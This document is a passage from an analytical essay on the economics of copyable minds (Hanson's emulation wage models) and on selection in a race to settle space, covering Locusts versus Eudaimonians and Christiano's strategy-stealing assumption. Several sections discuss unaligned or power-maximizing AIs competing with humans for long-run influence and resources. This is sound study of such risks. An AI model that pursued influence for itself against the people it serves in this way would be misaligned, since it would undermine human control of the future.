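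Low wages follow from copying by ordinary supply and demand. The claims about values are less well supported. Hanson's prediction requires that people differ greatly in the relevant respects and that a copy's attitudes largely persist through a hard life, but he gives no measure of either.

### A growth model with manufactured labour

Four years later, Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers into a standard growth model. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, ordinary computers M and all other capital K:

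Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents α, β and γ set how much each input matters. Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine intelligences U able to replace them:

L = H + U

Most of the result follows from treating machine intelligence as an addition to the supply of labour. Each one lowers the value of every worker, as one more person would. Ordinary computers multiply what human labour can do, so having more of them raises that value.

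Hanson assumes that a worker's pay equals the output that one more worker would add, that factories can produce machines instantly, that the interest rate is constant, and that investors shift money until no kind of capital offers a better return than another. While computers are expensive nobody builds machine workers, U is zero, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in recent history. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until one more of them earns as much as one more ordinary computer. From then on,

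wage = (I − p) × P

where P is the price of computers, I is the interest rate and p is the rate at which computer prices change, which is negative because they fall. With I and p constant, the wage is proportional to P. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages, for people as well as machines.

Hanson chose cautious numbers: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with human population growing by 1.5% a year, general technology improving by 1% a year and computer prices halving every two years. Without machine intelligence, the economy in the model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years. With it, the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles in 18 months. The number of machine workers grows by about 80% a year, so output per worker keeps falling.

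He then tested how much the result depends on using the simplest version of the model. If people will pay extra for services that only humans can provide, perhaps for the status, machines can't take over part of the economy. Human wages then rise with world output, which doubles every 27 months in his example. In another version, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. Wages rise while machines do few jobs. Once machines do most jobs, wages fall if the human advantage in the remaining jobs has an upper limit, but could keep rising if it doesn't.

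The paper defends its high growth rates by citing Hanson's own projection from historical trends. His median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. That date has passed, and world output still takes roughly two decades to double. This counts against the projection, which he presented as very uncertain. The model gives no date for its fast phase, which begins whenever machines can replace workers cheaply.

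### Rich owners and poor workers

In the same model, people can become richer while their wages collapse. Suppose a woman earns $40,000 a year from work and $10,000 from investments, and keeps a constant fraction of the world's capital. After six years, her wages have halved three times, to $5,000, and her investment income has doubled four times, to $160,000. She would have to reinvest part of that income to keep her fraction of the fast-growing capital, but she would still be far better off than before. A neighbour who started with $50,000 a year from work and owned no investments would earn $6,250.

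Caplan accepts this part of the account. In *What the Future Holds*, he restates his and Hanson's shared conclusion that machines will vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence, while humans will consume much more because they own more than their own labour. Hanson told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that all humans would have to retire but would collectively be rich and get richer fast. He did not specify how many individuals would be like the neighbour.

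In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify before the transition to uploads, for example by exchanging a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. He thought governments should tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers, rather than ban copying. He conceded that political systems often fail to find bargains that would benefit everyone. He also noted that, if each copy is counted as an individual, the policy would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

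The owners' wealth is safe only while the workers respect their property rights. Hanson asked what would happen if uploads refused to repay their loans and seized other capital, and compared this to short people rising up against tall ones. He argued that such revolts are rare because the groups live together and no one knows which group would be attacked next. He therefore recommended fully integrating uploads into society and warned against treating them as property. The comparison is weaker when one side no longer needs the other for anything, as the model describes for human labour.

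### Work and leisure in the age of emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) worked out how people might live in such an economy ("em" is his word for an emulation). He assumed that markets would be competitive and lightly regulated, and that engineers could make only small useful changes to a brain. He also expected that when ems arrived, other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability. The last assumption now looks doubtful, because AI systems trained on data have advanced much faster than brain emulation.

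Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments are available. He also expects differences in pay to shrink. In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson reasons that if firms now hire fewer lawyers because lawyers cost more than janitors, an em economy would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

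Ems would tend to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. "Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and retire or end when it is over, would do most of the work. They would cut labour costs by a factor of two or three. Most wages would go to copies of about 1,000 original people. Hanson predicts that these ems would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and good at getting up early, because those traits go with productivity today.

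Ems would be poor only in that their pay barely covered the cost of running them. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and would spend their leisure in comfortable, beautiful virtual surroundings. Hanson's future is therefore much less bleak than Bostrom's story of joyless drudgery, although the two start from similar economics. The ems keep friendship, romance and religion mainly because Hanson assumes that employers must use human minds almost whole.

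Caplan doubts that ems would remain so human. Writing on Econlib (2016), he argues that employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so ems would differ only modestly from other AIs and talk of their love lives would be silly. His view is supported by how strict the selection would be. If employers chose a thousand people out of eight billion, or one in eight million, they could find workers quite unlike the productive people Hanson describes. The fact that most successful workers today are married is weak evidence about the one in eight million who would most readily do without company.

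People might come to accept what now seems dreadful even without selection. In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson argues that human morality is flexible under competitive pressure, and that people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery and the killing of unproductive elders when their culture was poor. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well", he writes. He gives this as a reason to expect ems to accept the deletion of copies. It is also evidence for the pessimists, since it means that the same people can become less compassionate.

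### Whether subsistence lives are worth living

Hanson thinks life near subsistence can be good. Most people before the industrial era lived close to it, as have almost all animals. He expects most ems would be glad to exist, partly because the minds copied, by their own choice or others', would be those that valued life even when it was hard. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes him telling readers who would still disown such descendants after studying them, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

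The disagreement is partly about whether total or average well-being matters. Someone who cares about the total might prefer 4,096 modest lives to one rich one. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) also considers digital minds whose claims to resources are stronger than any human's. Such claims could arise from the vast collective benefits of mass production.

A second disagreement is about whose well-being counts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) represents it with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, AI is strictly a tool, and an economy that diverts large resources to AI agents is a catastrophe. At λ = 1, the agents count as humanity's descendants. Choosing λ is a moral judgment that wage data cannot settle. The paper expresses the hope that humans who use computing power to verify what AI agents do might come to share preferences with them, because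 both would be modelling the same universe. But that would at most make them agree about facts, and two agents with identical beliefs about a forest can still disagree about whether to cut it down.

### Recent economic models

In a review of the economic theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share of output. The effect on wages is less certain, because workers could receive a smaller share of output and still earn more if output grew enough. In their account, the effect depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

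Wages also depend on how easily AI can replace workers, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. This is low when production needs both inputs and infinite when either can do all the other's work. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI reduces labour's share of income once the elasticity exceeds 1, but it reduces the wage itself only above about 3.03. Between those values, workers get a smaller share of a larger total income, and their wages rise. Hanson's sum L = H + U makes the elasticity infinite, well above the higher threshold. The newer result doesn't contradict his, but it makes the Malthusian conclusion depend on AGI being a very close substitute for people.

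Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about automation. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise wages. They also estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16% of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. This is good evidence about machines that take over tasks while the number of workers changes slowly. But copying increases the number of workers and so reduces capital per worker, on which their result depends.

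In some models, human wages stay up because of the equation chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) treats human labour and AGI labour as separate factors, raised to the powers β1 and β2 and multiplied together. If β2 is 0.3 and the number of AGIs grows 4,096-fold while everything else stays the same, human wages rise about twelvefold and the pay of each AGI falls to about 1/340 of its earlier level. But this equation assumes that people remain indispensable, because output is zero without human workers. The paper still warns that economic power could concentrate entirely among the owners of AGI capital.

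*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into types. After AI takes over, workers it can replace all move into building AI, while the wage of those needed only for final goods tracks total output. This second group has the same protection as workers in Hanson's jobs reserved for humans, but only as long as AI cannot do their jobs.

A limit on useful copies would not necessarily protect wages. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), congestion makes extra labour less productive, which the paper treats as preserving a role for human workers. Congestion may well stop firms from adding AGIs, but it does so by lowering the output that one more worker adds, and that added output sets the wage in a competitive market.

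The recent papers support Hanson's claim that copying would lower wages if AGIs could do everything people do, but they weaken any claim that partial automation must impoverish workers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports an estimate by Barnett of roughly 33% that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and 67% within a century. Such estimates are harder to assess, because a growth model yields them only after someone has assigned probabilities to its assumptions.

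### What the wage result requires

The fall to running cost needs several conditions to hold together.

- AGIs can do whole jobs, and no large class of work remains for which customers insist on humans.
- Builders can add copies faster than they can add the factories, land and energy that make workers productive.
- Somebody profits from paying for a copy. With emulations this means that courts enforce their debts, or that someone owns them.
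- Enough minds are willing to work at the low wage, or have no say in the matter.
- Suppliers compete and do not agree to hold back.
- No government limits copying or enforces a higher wage.

Hanson states some of these assumptions himself. In the passage quoted on Econlib, he assumes that enough ems will copy themselves to fill new openings and that they have not organized to avoid competing. The second assumption is less safe because copies of one person might find it easy to organize. Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could also limit its numbers to keep its pay up, but only if no other group supplied the same kind of work, since a single rival could undercut it.

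In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent near-subsistence wages by regulating copying, but he thinks this would require strong surveillance that is hard to manage. A legal limit on copying in one country would raise wages there and might send the work elsewhere. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply to his long-run argument, starts with six ways humanity might avoid subsistence living and warns against calling an outcome inevitable because one cannot think of an alternative.

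AGIs that are not emulations meet some of these conditions more easily. A company that owns an AGI doesn't need its consent to run a million copies, and the AGI may have no preference about its income. Customers may then pay the owner for the AGI's work without the AGI earning a wage, and competition would push the price towards running cost in the same way.

### Falling wages and vanishing values

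Hanson's 1998 model has variables for wages, population and growth but none for what anyone cares about. His investors each consume a constant fraction of output, so patient owners never grow richer relative to extravagant ones. The model cannot show that competition removes values, because its assumptions exclude the process by which that would happen. Hanson predicted that frills would disappear in a different work, his 1994 essay, where he argued that selection would favour lineages with the highest financial return.

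Low wages would make some values harder to act on. A worker whose pay barely covers its hardware cannot support an orchestra or take a year off to care for a friend. But the surplus would go to owners of capital, land and energy. If they kept their share of the economy and spent a tenth of their income on music, spending on music would double every 18 months in Hanson's example, even as wages halved every two years. Support for music would then depend on whether these owners lost their share to others who reinvested that tenth.

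Cheap labour would also make some good things cheaper. A hospice that can now afford one nurse could employ hundreds of skilled, patient ones if each cost little more than its hardware. We could not tell from their wage whether these nurses had good lives, because that would depend on what they were.

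## Models of a race to settle space

An owner who spends a tenth of her income on music can keep doing so as long as the law protects the rest of her property. There is no such protection in space, because nobody owns the stars yet. As Bostrom warned, faster settlers would get there first and could end up with most of the matter and energy that anyone can ever reach, whatever they want it for.

### Seeds and oases

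Most later discussion starts from the model in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998). Hanson wrote it for people who search for alien civilizations, some of whom expected selection to favour gentle ones. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive societies do not last long once they invent weapons that could destroy them, so those that survive long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to conquer it. Hanson looked at a later stage, when a civilization has survived and its colonies have begun to diverge.

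In Hanson's model a "seed", a probe able to build a colony, lands at an "oasis", such as a star. The colony grows by using up local resources and then launches seeds of its own, most of which break down or hit something on the way. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that each colony is free to act on its wishes, and that technology has stopped improving. He also assumes that the first seed to land at an empty oasis gets it, since seeds flying at a large fraction of the speed of light would be hard to police and nobody could enforce an earlier claim.

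After enough generations, selection determines how colonists at the front behave. Suppose a group there could keep pace with the front and also grow in number. Some of its members could trade part of that growth for speed, by leaving each oasis a little earlier or flying a little farther before stopping, and they would pull ahead. The old front would no longer be the front. This can continue until there is no growth left to trade. Let R be the resources a colony has gathered when it launches, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. At a stable front,

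R / (C × A) = 1

so on average each colony produces a single successor. A colony that can afford a trillion seeds sends them so far that only one in a trillion survives. Colonists would also pay a great deal for tougher seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant, halving it lets a million seeds do the work of a trillion, so each seed could cost up to a million times as much and still be worth buying.

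The same trade-off sets how long colonists stay. While a colony is growing fast, waiting yields many more seeds, so if the danger is constant, they leave only once growth slows. Colonists who fall behind the front find fewer empty oases, and each generation stays longer than the last. But once growth falls below a certain rate, they leave to chase the front rather than build a stable civilization where they are.

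Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Neither this paper nor his later essay on the subject estimates what fraction of all resources would burn, though the paper's title suggests colossal waste. The model allows a great deal to survive. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter blocks less than 1% of each star's light. Hanson suggests that a wave of colonists could have passed by and left such stars alone, because collecting most of a star's light might take too long for colonists in a hurry.

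Slower colonists with other aims could then use what the first wave had left behind. Hanson says this is perhaps the most serious issue his analysis neglects. A second wave that starts from the same place and travels at 79% of the first wave's speed reaches about half the volume the first has reached. At 90% of the speed, it reaches 73% of the volume.

The lack of visible signs of alien civilizations is not evidence for the model. Hanson acknowledges that it would be no puzzle if stars almost never give rise to a civilization that spreads.

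### A crucial era for coordination

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) described the same race for general readers and asked what could prevent it. He thinks the outcome depends on how well our descendants coordinate during a "crucial era" that begins when competitive travel between stars first becomes possible. While the home region is still growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces to overrun anyone who leaves against its wishes. That threat weakens as growth and innovation slow. Once enough colonists of different kinds are far away and moving fast, the home region can no longer reward or punish them, and no later agreement can bring them back.

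In Hanson's extreme case of successful coordination, a stable central government keeps every colonist's personality nearly the same for a million years. If those colonists all wanted to expand slowly, they would.

Without coordination, he expects settlers at the front to spend very little on luxuries and live about as hard a life as most wild animals, though he says they could still find value, nobility and happiness in it. He declines to predict much about their art or the kinds of minds they would have, which limits what the model can show. Selection at the front acts on how fast seeds travel and how quickly colonies grow, so a conscious colonist and an unconscious one would be equally fit if they did equally well on both.

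The essay also argues that the wave need not leave empty space behind it. If a few colonists stay at an oasis after the others launch, their descendants can fill the surrounding region, which Hanson expects would turn it from "dead and empty to lively and full". Selection would work only weakly against this habit, because it uses a tiny fraction of the resources of colonies that are already far behind the front. He also thinks that a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. Long after the race, most of space would therefore reflect whichever stay-behind habits the fastest settlers happened to carry. Hanson calls these habits somewhat arbitrary, and they could be good ones.

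He sees at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. Others often make a stronger claim, citing his scenario as the likely result of uncoordinated expansion.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman asked how much a good civilization would lose in a race to settle space. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that start expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The "Eudaimonians" want to turn star systems into many people leading rich, happy lives. The "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win nearly everything, there would be little anyone could do. But if the two split the universe evenly and wasted nothing, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

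Shulman mainly argues that the Eudaimonians can expand at close to top speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start spending on welfare. Their probes need to carry an instruction to make this switch, and he tries to estimate how much it would slow them down. A self-copying probe already needs an AI, star charts and a vast technical library. He supposes that the extra instruction would add about a billionth to this data, and that the rest of the probe could outweigh the data by orders of magnitude. The Eudaimonians might then travel a trillionth slower. While the Locusts covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, which light crosses in less than four days. Chance delays from dust or uneven distances between stars would matter far more.

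These are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their accuracy. If the true penalty were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would end up 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

If reachable space were infinite, any speed penalty would eventually be fatal. Over a trillion trillion light-years, a penalty of one trillionth becomes a lag of a trillion light-years, and the Locusts would surround their rivals. Shulman replies that the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has an end. Like Bostrom, he expects error correction to keep copies of the instruction accurate, though this would not stop a colony from changing its mind.

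Last, he argues that the Eudaimonians would waste less than the locusts. Locusts behind the front would keep burning resources for tiny gains, for example by dismantling whole clusters of galaxies to build telescopes that could briefly help the front move a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would copy such methods only where they increased the resources that would eventually support good lives. They would cut back as the reachable universe filled up and there was less left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last oases they settled.

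The trillionth therefore measures only the burden of carrying good intentions. Shulman gives no figure for how much both sides would burn on the way, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees a problem there. In a July 2025 talk, "Can goodness compete?", he imagined Locusts that arrive in a new galaxy and burn it to reach the next one 1% faster. Over 10 billion light-years, that would put them 100 million light-years ahead. Eudaimonians would arrive second unless they burned galaxies too, which would leave them little to enjoy. Two rivals who both want to use the galaxies later can gain by agreeing not to burn them, but the Locusts would refuse such a deal because they want to burn them. This case depends on whether burning a galaxy could add that much speed, which is a narrower question than whether good agents can always copy their rivals' methods.

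### What extra speed costs

The kinetic energy of a moving object, per unit of its mass, is

(γ − 1)c², where γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. A probe that has to stop must also carry its braking fuel from the start. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the minimum mass for a perfect rocket that turns fuel entirely into light. The table combines the two formulas and measures energy in kilograms of matter converted completely into energy.

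| Speed (share of c) | Energy to launch 1 kg | Years to cross 1,000 light-years | Launch mass per kg of payload, with braking fuel | Energy to launch that mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 kg | 1,111 | 4.4 kg | 5.6 kg |
| 0.99 | 6.1 kg | 1,010 | 14 kg | 86 kg |
| 0.999 | 21 kg | 1,001 | 45 kg | 955 kg |

Raising a spacecraft's speed from 0.9 to 0.99 of light speed multiplies the energy needed per kilogram by about 4.7 and saves 101 years over 1,000 light-years. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the energy by another 3.5 and saves only 9 years. If the spacecraft also carries fuel for braking, the first step multiplies the energy by about 15 and the second by about 11.

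These numbers may mean that burning more resources would gain little. A probe at 0.99 of light speed can never go more than about 1% faster, so Carlsmith's Locusts could get their 1% only if the front was slower than that to begin with. The total mass needed is also small by cosmic standards. Sandberg mentions payloads from under a milligram to 500 tonnes. Sending one 500-tonne payload at 0.999 of light speed to each of 400 billion stars, roughly the highest common estimate for the Milky Way, would use about 0.3% of the Moon's mass. This assumes perfect engines and complete conversion of matter into energy, which Sandberg allows a mature civilization. Even if the mission needed a million times more mass, it would use about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's mass.

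The other reading assumes that the first to arrive takes everything. A trip of a billion light-years takes about 9 million years less at 0.999 of the speed of light than at 0.99, and a lead of a single day could be enough to win a galaxy. A settler might then use resources worth almost as much as the galaxy to gain that day. If both sides do so, they use up those resources and still arrive at the same time.

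A simple contest model illustrates the difference between the two readings. Two rivals each hold half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend a and b of their holdings, the first wins a share of the new galaxy equal to a^r / (a^r + b^r), where r measures how strongly extra spending affects who wins. When neither can do better by changing its spending, each spends r/4 of a galaxy. That is half of its holdings if r = 1, but only 0.5% if r = 0.01. The energy figures suggest that r is small for speed, because after a certain point more energy adds almost no speed.

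The race could shift from speed to numbers, however. Sandberg considers how dust and braking fuel limit a probe's speed. A fast probe breaks apart if it hits a large enough grain. He points out that once both sides fly at the limit, neither has an advantage, and launching becomes a gamble that the rival's probe will fail or arrive later. That could tempt both sides to launch many unreliable probes. The physics of speed is much clearer than whether sending a thousand probes to each star would win many more stars than sending ten.

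The speed of settlement also depends on engines. With fusion rockets, Sandberg's formula implies that a probe moving at 0.9 of light speed would need about 236,000 kg at launch for each kilogram it brought to a stop at its destination. At 0.99 it would need about 4.6 billion kg. Settlers without better engines would probably travel more slowly or find other ways to brake, such as using the expansion of the universe on very long trips. A slower front would leave more room to go 1% faster. But that gain would not take anything like a galaxy's resources, because the same formulas imply that going 1% faster than 0.9 of light speed would take about 64% more energy.

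### How many rounds selection gets

Hanson's result depends on many generations of settlement, and he assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage. Sandberg had earlier outlined a plan that would use a small fraction of one solar system to send probes to every reachable galaxy, then launch a second round to the stars inside each. He notes that this plan has few generations, so competitive pressure may lead to different strategies.

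Occasional stops would still help a probe travel farther, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. One launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops to accelerate again every billion years, but stopping more often adds almost no distance. Clusters of galaxies will lose contact with one another in about 100 billion years, which leaves time for roughly a hundred such stops. Selection between galaxies would have far fewer rounds than natural selection has had on Earth, though short hops within a galaxy could allow many more.

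Starting conditions would matter more if there were few generations. Sandberg finds that if two groups race openly from the same place, the richer one wins, because it can send the same probes to the same destinations a little faster. A poorer group can concentrate on a few targets, but a richer rival that knows its plan can do the same. By this reasoning, Eudaimonians who started with more resources than the Locusts could beat them to every star they wanted.

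According to a comment on Carlsmith's talk, a rush to launch might also handicap people who want time to think. Sandberg's calculation makes this less worrying while technology is still improving. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay, so a 1,000-year pause makes up for itself if it produces a gain of one part in a million. Once technology has stopped improving, waiting brings no further gain in speed, and each year of debate gives a rival a year's lead.

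### Whether a settled star is safe

Shulman's patient Eudaimonians benefit from waiting only if they can keep what they reach. Sandberg assumes they can. A civilization able to turn matter into energy could threaten to destroy its own resources, so an invader seeking those resources would lose by attacking. This threat is more credible from an agent that cares only about denying a rival than from one whose star system is home to a trillion happy people. Groups that value lives are vulnerable to extortion for the same reason.

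Another commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks defence in space is about 80% likely to have the advantage in most respects, and so expects completely unrestrained competition with Locusts to lose about 20% of the value of the future. This estimate, the best-known in the dispute, assumes that everything is lost if attackers have the advantage and nothing is lost if defenders do. But good defences also protect whatever the Locusts reach first. If Locusts were as numerous and as fast as everyone else, they would settle about half of all stars, and the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. The 20% figure is reasonable if Locusts are rare from the start and the race itself uses up few resources.

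Much of the 2026 discussion concluded that space warfare favours the defender. Beren Millidge, who says he is not a physicist, argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that an attacker would probably use more resources in a war between two mature, galaxy-wide civilizations than it could gain by colonizing what was left. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the argument that invasion fleets do badly because they cannot count on finding help on arrival and must carry their own braking fuel. By the table above, an attacker needs 86 kg of matter for each kilogram that arrives at 0.99 of light speed and stops, while the defender can draw on everything already there. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, considered two such civilizations in neighbouring galaxies, a case meant to favour the attacker,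 and counted only three viable classes of weapon under known physics.

A projectile that does not need to stop takes far fewer resources to send, but it can only destroy. Hanson similarly suggested in 2008 that long-distance weapons might be feasible even where conquest was not. So easy defence would probably deter Locusts, who want resources, better than it would deter enemies who want their victims dead. Millidge makes an exception for attackers driven by ideology or hatred.

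His other exception is a young civilization that a mature one could wipe out with a first strike using few resources. This matters for the race because every colony is young when it is founded, and Hanson expected seeds behind the front to fight over newly occupied oases. A Eudaimonian colony would have to build defences before anything else, the same kind of delay that Shulman already asks of it.

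Vacuum decay would be harder to guard against. This is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached, however strong the defences around each star. The comment that raised the problem of launch races also warns that, if triggering such a collapse is possible, an agent with few resources could destroy everything unless others policed all of settled space.

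## Whether good values must be a handicap

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep pace with the Locusts by settling first and spending later, and the same reply works for contests over markets, territory or computing power. An agent's growth depends on what it does, whatever its reasons. So an agent that wants a good far future can save, invest and fight exactly like a power-maximizer, an agent that wants growth and resources for their own sake. Their behavior would differ only at the end, when the first agent began to spend its winnings on what it cared about. If the reply is sound, many of the values that looked like handicaps in step 3 of the argument put an agent that can wait at very little disadvantage.

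### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this reply its usual name in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of about the same size has an analogous strategy for gaining about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, computing power, allies and anything else that its owner can later use for any purpose. Because the assumption compares groups of similar size, it implies only that good agents would roughly keep the share of influence they started with, not that they would win.

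The name comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could open anywhere, ignore that move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

This proof is stronger than anything available for AGIs. It assumes that a winning strategy exists, so the player who copies can use it. The rules of the game also guarantee that an extra mark does no harm, but an extra concern, such as a concern for animals, might put an agent at a disadvantage. Christiano did not claim to have proved his version. He meant it as an assumption for judging whether a method of aligning AIs would lead to an acceptable outcome.

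Wei Dai, a computer engineer commenting on the essay, doubted that people could copy a subtle plan they did not understand. Christiano answered that their AIs would judge which resources were worth having, and would know as much about this as rival AIs did. This answer holds only if those AIs serve the people they work for, so it depends on solving the alignment problem.

Dai also worried about people who care too little about the long term. Christiano granted that this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage, but he thought it would not change the competition afterwards. Dai replied that even so, humanity could lose much of what the future might have contained. They may both be right, since losing half of everything once would be a disaster but would leave the other half, whereas a small loss every year would eventually take everything.

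### Why selection rewards patience

Take two investors who each start with $1 million and earn 5% a year. The first spends 1% of her wealth on concerts at the end of every year, and the second spends nothing. After t years, her wealth as a fraction of his is

0.99^t

The rate of return doesn't affect the ratio of their fortunes because it multiplies both equally. After 100 years she has $48 million and has spent another $12.5 million on music, while he has $131.5 million. After 500 years she has less than 1% of his wealth, and after 1,000 years about 1/23,000 of it. Even if he lost half his money on the first day, he would overtake her in 69 years.

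The second investor's reason for waiting doesn't affect the calculation. He may want only power and never spend a cent, or he may love music more than she does and plan to found a thousand orchestras in the year 3000. Selection works against spending early, so loving music is a handicap only for people who cannot put off spending on it.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, had already argued that selection favours patience. People who care more about the future may have more children as a way to influence it, and those who care what government looks like in 100 years will use their political influence on that rather than on this year's victories. He predicted that, if selection works efficiently, the people with the most influence over the world a thousand years from now will be those who today care what happens then. Selection would remove wishes about one's own life and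 leave wishes for distant generations, which he thinks resemble people's moral views. He therefore expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. He thought that, by his own values, a world shaped by everyone's long-term wishes might be ten times worse than one shaped by his values, but probably not a thousand times worse.

He gives two reasons why nature does not look like this. Animals do not plan backwards from a distant goal, so they pursue food, territory and sex only if they already want them. They also cannot pass on their values accurately, because a child is a very inexact copy of its parents. Charitable foundations have the same problem, because they have to hire from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's. AGIs that planned far ahead and copied themselves exactly would escape both limits, so natural selection would be a poor guide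 to what competition would do to them.

The patience argument works only for values that can wait. Nobody can put off relieving a dying patient's pain for a thousand years, and the same is true of leisure, friendship and kindness to animals alive today. An agent that cares about these things for their own sake is in the same position as the first investor, and the pessimists are right about what happens to it.

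Waiting also has to end at some point. In any year when rivals are still growing, the second investor does better by waiting another year, and if he starts to spend, he becomes the first investor. Shulman's argument avoids this problem because the reachable universe is finite and the race for it ends. In a contest without a natural end, patient agents could enjoy what they had gathered only if it were safe from rivals that kept growing.

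In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson argues that people who really cared about the distant future would study competition more than others do, because the longer a species is at a disadvantage against a rival, the less likely it is to survive. Such people would ask which groups will compete, which to join and how to win, partly through cooperation. He suspects that most people who claim to take long views do so to signal their values to their associates.

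### Patient people with bad aims

Patience is not the same as kindness. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, tests Christiano's argument with the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x × (f − f̄)

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows only while the group spreads faster than average.

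Crawford begins with a favourable case in which patient altruists make up 1% of the population, everyone else cares only about the near term, and the altruists spread 50% faster. After ten periods they make up about 60%. If they spread only 10% faster, he says, they reach 5% within seven periods. His equation gives about 17 periods, though the altruists still take over in the end.

He then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the far future but want something terrible from it. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8, against 1.5 for the altruists and 1 for everyone else. The altruists' share peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics already hold about half. By period 20 the altruists are back to about 1%.

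The rates are invented, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead for long. He finds it just as implausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. Careful, impartial benevolence may appeal to more people in peaceful and prosperous times, but Nazism in the 1930s and Maoism in the 1960s spread quickly when people were afraid and wanted to belong to something. Altruists may have better judgment and be more willing to compromise, which would give them influence beyond their numbers, but fanatics may be more willing to seize power. He concludes that we should be deeply uncertain about which group will shape the future.

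This is a good objection to Christiano's optimism but a weaker one to the strategy-stealing assumption. Crawford's fanatics win because he assumes they spread faster, which leaves open what could make them do so. His model also describes people who convert one another, whereas an AGI that gains ground by buying hardware and running more copies of itself doesn't need to recruit anybody.

### Labour, values and the things they protect

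Carlsmith's 2025 talk is the most careful attempt to find where copying a rival would fail. He first separates labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Most workers today fill all three roles, because they direct their own work and do it for their own benefit.

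Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive, but he thinks human values could still direct AI labour. Each person might have an AI that earns money and fights off threats as ruthlessly as any other AI, then gives that person the proceeds to spend on a pleasant life. He finds this strange, and he doubts that values separate so neatly from the minds that hold them.

Getting an AI to pursue good aims may take more resources than getting it to pursue crude, easily measured ones, such as clicks. Researchers call these extra resources an alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes the tax is zero and asks whether good values would still lose because of their content.

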